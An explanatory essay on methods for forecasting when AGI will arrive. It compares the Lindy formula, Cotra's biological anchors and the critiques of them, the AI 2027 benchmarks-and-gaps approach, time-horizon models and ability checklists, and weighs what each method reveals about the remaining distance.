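All these models leave out evidence about how close the goal is. Davidson lists this as a weakness of his own method and notes that some people consider such evidence the most important kind. In 2021 he thought his near-term probabilities were too high because they did not account for how far AI then was from AGI. The same omission can make them too low after advances as large as those since 2021. The models are useful mainly because they make forecasters state an initial estimate separately from the evidence that led them to revise it.

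### Preparing for an early or late arrival

A wide distribution leaves substantial probability at both ends. In a working paper that MIRI's *New Paper* summarizes, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen used a Pareto distribution to forecast when researchers will know how much further progress AGI needs. They compared this to predicting when an airplane will start taxiing to the runway rather than when it will take off. They concluded that such a distribution favors short-term strategies much more than a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same median does. The table compares the Lindy formula and a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ten years, both with a median of 30 years.

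| Arrival | Lindy formula | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 14% | 0.6% |
| Within 10 years | 25% | 2% |
| After more than 60 years | 33% | 0.1% |

Someone who hears only "about thirty years" might postpone all preparation. Doing so for the first decade would be fairly safe under the bell curve, but the Lindy formula gives a one-in-four chance that the goal will be reached within that decade.

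Early arrival also leaves less time for others to help. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, assumes that each doubling of work on AI safety adds about the same chance of solving the problem. An extra year of work then matters more when the total is small, as it will be if AI comes soon. He compared work aimed at human-level AI within 20 years with work aimed at its arrival 20 to 70 years away. In the first comparison below, "relevance" measures how useful work done now would be in each case:

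relative value = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × ratio of total work

Median estimates from a few colleagues gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Extra work aimed at early arrival was therefore about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at late arrival, even though they considered early arrival less than a quarter as likely. When Cotton-Barratt assumed that today's work attracts more work later, work aimed at late arrival became about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival, because a longer wait gives that growth more time. He did not treat either figure as reliable, but concluded that neither kind of work was clearly a waste.

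In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord draws similar advice from his own forecast. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years. He warns officials not to pick whichever date in such a range suits them, and compares an official who does so to a mayor who ignores a 20 percent chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Waiting for better information will not help much, since he expects the uncertainty to last until the changes are under way.

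But Ord also worries that people who work on AI safety may be acting as if AGI will arrive early, instead of merely preparing in case it does. Training students, founding a research field or writing a book can take years to have an effect, and may do the most good if AGI arrives later. When Ord began *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, he wondered whether AGI would come too soon for the book to matter. He published it in 2020, and it did have time to influence people.

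## Estimating the remaining distance from other evidence

Lindy's law and Davidson's priors start from the fact that nobody has built AGI yet. Other forecasters look for evidence of how far away AGI is. They ask how much computation a brain performs, which abilities AI still lacks, or what AI will be able to do next year. If any of these established the end point, forecasters could apply the time-left formula to AGI as they would to a drive between two towns.

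### Biological anchors

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so its computing power can serve as an anchor, an outside measure of how much computing the goal might require. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from studies of the retina that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to match this, and human-level AI to arrive, around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, as Yudkowsky notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), but human-level AI did not follow.

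Moravec estimated the compute needed to run a brain, whereas Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute that might be needed to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based this estimate on the training methods of 2020, then estimated when developers could afford that much compute.

Two of Cotra's anchors count computation directly. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied the brain's roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI models need far more data than a child does. She then lowered the probability of amounts that companies could already afford. DeepMind had spent about 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of roughly a million dollars, on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra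 reasoned that if a little more were enough to transform the economy, some company would probably have done it. This adjustment raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

The evolution anchor covers every animal since the first neurons:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The second factor is estimated from nematodes, which are tiny worms. About 10²¹ of them are alive at any time, and each performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, for a total of about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra thought engineers could probably do better than evolution. By this estimate, training AlphaStar to play StarCraft took less computation than evolution performs in one second. Evolution used far more to produce the first animals with neurons, which resembled small jellyfish and lacked the abilities the game requires.

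Her other four anchors start from the brain's speed and use a formula:

training compute = F × H × N

F is the computation per second of experience, which she set at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the brain's. H is the "effective horizon", the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. N is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. With a horizon of about nine hours (32,000 seconds), her median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP implies about 10¹⁴ examples. The table gives her medians, along with the weights listed in a summary by Epoch AI.

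| Anchor | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to decades | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The genome anchor assumes a model with only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome, but a horizon of years. The remaining 10 percent of the weight goes to the possibility that even the evolution anchor's total is too low.

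Cotra called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A model can learn to write a grammatical reply from feedback on each word, but it may need months of experience to learn how to acquire a new profession. In one of her examples, a fixed share of the training data comes from the shortest tasks, the same share of the rest from the next shortest, and so on. Nobody had measured this share, and lowering it from 80 percent to 20 percent raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, so training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

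To convert estimates of the compute required into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. She capped each trend and estimated an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100, rounding the median to 2050.

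Other inputs that she considered defensible gave very different dates. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the chance of arrival by 2036 as 2 percent with her conservative settings, 18 percent with her best guesses and 45 percent with her aggressive settings. The median arrival date was 2090 with the conservative settings and 2040 with the aggressive ones.

### Whether the brain determines what engineers need

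Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he splits the timing of AGI into three factors. The first is the available computing power, which is easy to plot. The second is knowledge of how to build AI, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge, and he thinks "we know almost nothing" about that. He adds that a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody takes that as an estimate of how much power the first AGI will use.

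He also expected compute estimates based on today's methods to usually be too high, because researchers rarely forget an efficient method once they have found it. He did not believe that better algorithms simply halve the compute required every few years. Cotra's rate, projected backwards, implied that programmers using the methods of 2006 could have reached professional strength at Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. He thought this plainly false, because a new method can do what the old one could not do with any realistic amount of compute.

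The main reply came from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which had published Cotra's report. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. He argues that training one enormous model is a brute-force way to build AI, so if it becomes affordable by 2050, somebody will probably have built AI by then, either that way or by a cheaper method. Epoch AI calls the resulting estimate a "soft upper bound".

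The bound holds only if the brute-force method works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that a much larger GPT-3 would level off at roughly the level expected of a GPT-4. The record since then is mixed. OpenAI's base models stalled after GPT-4, then improved quickly in 2026. The leading systems are still large neural networks, which favors Cotra's view, but developers did not build them by enlarging GPT-3 alone.

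Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away, as Cotra's did. Karnofsky answered that his own median was forty years and that others had read Cotra's report and settled on fifteen or less. These differences show that the report doesn't automatically lead readers to thirty years, but they also suggest that much of each reader's estimate came from something other than the report.

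### Which parameters proved wrong

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He drew on work by John Crox, who had compared the model's inputs with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. She made a small error by leaving out the growing length of training runs, and a large one by underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make compute about 1.3 times as effective each year, but the actual factor was about 3.

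Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because progress might be faster on a narrow, well-defined task than on a transformative one. Later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the study's. Even the study's unadjusted rate, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year, would have been too slow.

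According to Alexander, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but the actual factor was 10.7. The table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor at those two rates, starting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, if growth never slowed.

| Compute required | Reached at 3.6 times a year | Reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ (lifetime) | 2029 | 2025 |
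| 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's median was later than the middle row suggests because she expected growth to slow. The anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, but at the faster rate they are only about twelve years apart. When Crox put the corrected figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

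The correction concerns speed, which anyone can now look up, so it does not show that the rest of the method was sound. The estimate of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is still untested, because no transformative AI exists to compare it with. A median of 2030 feels right to many people in 2026, but they may be wrong too. Only the lifetime anchor has been tested much, since AI passed its median in about 2025 on these figures.

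*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Yudkowsky's objection stands. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is roughly right. If five factors are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the product is typically off by a factor of four or five. But multiplying fails when one factor has no connection with the answer, and the essay argues that the computation in nematodes probably has nothing to do with how humans became intelligent. Alexander had pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the date. This does not reassure the critic, because a method that produced two absurd anchors may have produced the plausible ones in the same way.

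David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog, found a more specific problem. Cotra had estimated how much less efficient AI would be than the brain partly by comparing other natural things with artificial counterparts, such as kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quotes his observation that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later. But Cotra's model starts from the compute requirement for 2020 specifically and reduces it for every later year of better algorithms. If the same comparisons would have given 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2000 or 2040, they cannot show how advanced the algorithms of 2020 were.

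Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that if Cotra had known the true rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date reasonable. Alexander replied that she had used the only suitable study available, and that a closer look had made him less suspicious. The commenter answered that Cotra's revision, which had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, changed about five inputs, so she had had room to choose. Cotra attributed the revision mostly to further thought and conversation, not to events. Neither Alexander nor the commenter could prove the point, but when several inputs are guesses, a forecaster can reach almost any date without making an obvious mistake, and may not notice doing so.

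The model gave less than a 10 percent chance of AI arriving as early as many people now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety at Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates of progress instead of ranges. Using ranges would have made both early and late dates more likely.

### Benchmarks, gaps and required time horizons

The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, dropped the brain and started from what AI could already do. Their first goal was a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms a leading company's best engineers at much lower cost. One of their two methods, called benchmarks and gaps, works in four steps:

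1. Choose a benchmark close to the goal and predict when AI will reach its top scores. They used RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning.
2. List what an AI with top scores would still lack. It might be unable to work on large codebases, handle projects that last months, or make progress when feedback is slow and unclear.
3. Estimate how long each gap will take to close at the current pace, and add time for gaps nobody has thought of.
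4. Adjust the total for changes in compute and for AI's own contribution to research.

Step 1 is ordinary extrapolation to a known point, and steps 2 and 3 cover the remaining distance, which consists of known and unknown gaps. Suppose AI reaches the top scores at the end of 2025 and needs two years to close the known gaps. It would then reach the goal at the end of 2028 if the unknown gaps take another year, or at the end of 2037 if they take ten, and the benchmark results are equally consistent with both forecasts.

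The gaps may also close more slowly than benchmark scores rise, since many of them involve abilities that nobody has found a good way to score. Writing down the list of gaps does, however, give critics something to correct. The forecasters changed their model after a detailed critique by the blogger titotal. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* estimates that the main correction moves the predicted date about nine months later.

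The AI Futures Project replaced this method with the AI Futures Model at the end of 2025. Like Cotra's, it predicts when effective compute will reach a required level, but the requirement comes from time horizons instead of biology. The forecasters decide how long a horizon the Automated Coder needs, then how much effective compute it will take to get there. The second decision depends on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. In a simplified version where the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes g times as long as the one before, n doublings take

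d × (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

If g is 1, this becomes n × d, as with ordinary exponential growth. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months. Six doublings would extend a 27-hour horizon to most of a work-year, and thirteen would extend it to more than a century of work.

| Each doubling takes | 6 doublings | 13 doublings | Unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 19 months | 30 months | 40 months |
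| The same time | 24 months | 52 months | never |
| 10% more time than the last | 31 months | 98 months | never |

If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, AI would reach any horizon within 40 months, so the horizon that the Automated Coder needs would hardly matter. If each doubling takes 10 percent more time, the same uncertainty about the required horizon adds more than five years of uncertainty to the forecast. METR's existing results fit steady and accelerating growth about equally well, so forecasters have to choose g, which sets how the doubling time changes, largely by judgment.

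The effect is larger in the full model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this one parameter can move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The full model has 33 parameters. METR's alternative has eight and predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see how the model arrives at a date, but the parameter values are no more certain.

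The project's forecasters moved their published dates earlier throughout 2026. In the first update, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The next update, by Lifland and colleagues, moved the dates slightly earlier and reported better evidence. In the latest, from November, the forecasters expect that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They base this mainly on METR's findings at Anthropic. Like the error in Cotra's model, this news concerns the speed of progress, and the forecasters still rely on their judgment about what the Automated Coder requires.

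### A checklist of abilities

A goal can also be a list of requirements. For example, *A Definition of AGI* lists ten equally weighted abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from people's results on many kinds of mental tests. An AI with a full score should match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
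|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total is a poor measure of distance because it depends on the weights. Suppose long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience, counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest. GPT-4 would then score 15 and GPT-5 would score 32. At that rate of improvement, a perfect score would be about ten years away instead of three and a half. Equal weights are simple, but they do not reflect how hard each ability is to develop.

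The separate scores are more useful. For each ability that GPT-5 lacked, Khoja and Hiscott judge whether it needs ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a shift as large as the transformer. They judge that almost everything needs only ordinary engineering. On one test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent, GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent, and the human average was 88.9 percent. They are less sure about intuitive physics, where the best models did only slightly better than chance at telling plausible videos from impossible ones.

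Long-term memory storage is the exception. Khoja and Hiscott think it needs a breakthrough, though probably not a paradigm shift. Khoja gives a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model with a total score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. No model can score above 90 without this ability, so his forecast is largely about when one breakthrough will happen. As evidence, he and Hiscott note that leading laboratories were paying attention to the problem and that their executives said they had ideas for solving it. This evidence supports an early date better than a rising total does, but researchers have also had many ideas for solving problems that then took decades.

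Later results have partly supported the analysis. Models have since solved most of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test on-the-spot reasoning. Vision has improved more slowly, and it still accounted for most of the mistakes that the best models made on *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026.

The list may also be incomplete. Psychologists arrived at these abilities by studying how people's test results differ. An ability that all healthy adults have to about the same degree produces few differences, so it may not appear in the theory. Judging which of a dozen half-finished tasks matters most today could be such an ability, or it could be a mixture of abilities already on the list. If something is missing, a model could score 100 and still be unable to do most jobs. A model might also do most jobs with a much lower score, for example by keeping good notes instead of storing memories as people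 do.

### Short-range tests

Anyone who is confident that AGI is more than ten years away should be able to name some easier feats that AI will not manage in the next two. Yudkowsky tested this by asking a panel of researchers for the least impressive such feat. One panelist ruled out a score of 80 percent on the pronoun puzzles, and the only other answer was a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking any. Within months, programs came close to the 80 percent mark, scoring about 70 percent on the puzzles.

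Conversely, someone who expects AGI within two years should be able to name impressive feats that AI will probably achieve within one year. If they answer that the last missing piece will come without warning, as fission did, they still cannot count a lack of warning signs as evidence that AGI is near.

To test a belief about distance, a question must get different answers from people who place the goal in different positions. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI by 2030 and another by 2060. They are asked whether, by the end of 2027, an AI will learn an unfamiliar office job over three months without retraining. The first gives 80 percent and the second 20 percent. If it happens, an observer should multiply the odds in favor of the first forecaster's view by

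0.8 / 0.2 = 4

If it does not, the observer should divide the odds by four. Three independent questions like this would change the odds by a factor of 64 if the answers all favored the same forecaster. But if the question is whether METR's longest time horizon will pass 100 hours, both forecasters might say 90 percent, and then the answer would not favor either of them.

Most scored forecasts about AI resemble the second question. For example, Cotra's January guess about METR's longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was nearly right. This is evidence that she understood the pace of the field, but it does not show how long a horizon AGI needs. Similarly, the forecasters who underestimated progress over the 18 months Todd studied should raise their estimates of speed, but they could still be right that the goal is distant.

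The dispute over the Mathematical Olympiad came closer to testing a difference in outlook. Christiano expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did, but both had thought a gold medal by 2025 unlikely, so the result favored Yudkowsky only slightly. Narayanan's proposed test, a general personal assistant, was clearer because his account of slow progress made such an assistant improbable, while many people with shorter timelines expected one.

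### What each method adds

Biological anchors add some information about the end point. Evolution produced brains, so a finite amount of computation is enough to produce one. The log-uniform prior needs an upper limit, and evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP can serve as that limit. At growth of 10.7 times a year, effective compute would have risen from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to about 5 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2026, leaving 11.3 tenfold increases below the limit. The next five years would cover 5.1 of them, so the prior gives about a 46 percent chance of success in that time. If compute instead grew 3.6 times a year over those five years, the chance would be 25 percent.

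That upper limit is partly a guess, because knowing how much computation evolution used does not tell engineers how to repeat it. If the limit is ten billion times higher, the chance at the faster rate drops from 46 to 24 percent. Someone who expects compute to keep growing and the brute-force method to work can therefore use anchors to argue against near-certainty that AGI is centuries away, but not to tell whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2045.

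The AI Futures Model contains less outside evidence about the end point. A required horizon of one work-year is a judgment about what software engineers do, and no measurement of past models can confirm it before an Automated Coder exists. But because the requirement is stated in work-years, people who know the work can debate it, while few people can debate the number of FLOP in a nematode. An engineer can explain why a large project needs more than a year of accumulated knowledge, or how a company could divide it into week-long pieces.

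Checklists divide the unknown distance into parts, some of which turn out to be small or already covered. Forecasters who thought in 2025 that on-the-spot reasoning would take decades, or that vision would be easy, have since learned something about the remaining distance. The parts that nobody has listed remain as uncertain as before. Short-range tests do not locate the end point, but they can show whose list deserves more trust. If a model learns a new job from experience in 2027, people who regarded continual learning as the last great obstacle will have to bring their dates forward or name another obstacle. If several well-funded attempts at continual learning have failed by 2030, Khoja and Hiscott will have been wrong about how hard it was, even if every other score on their list has reached ten.
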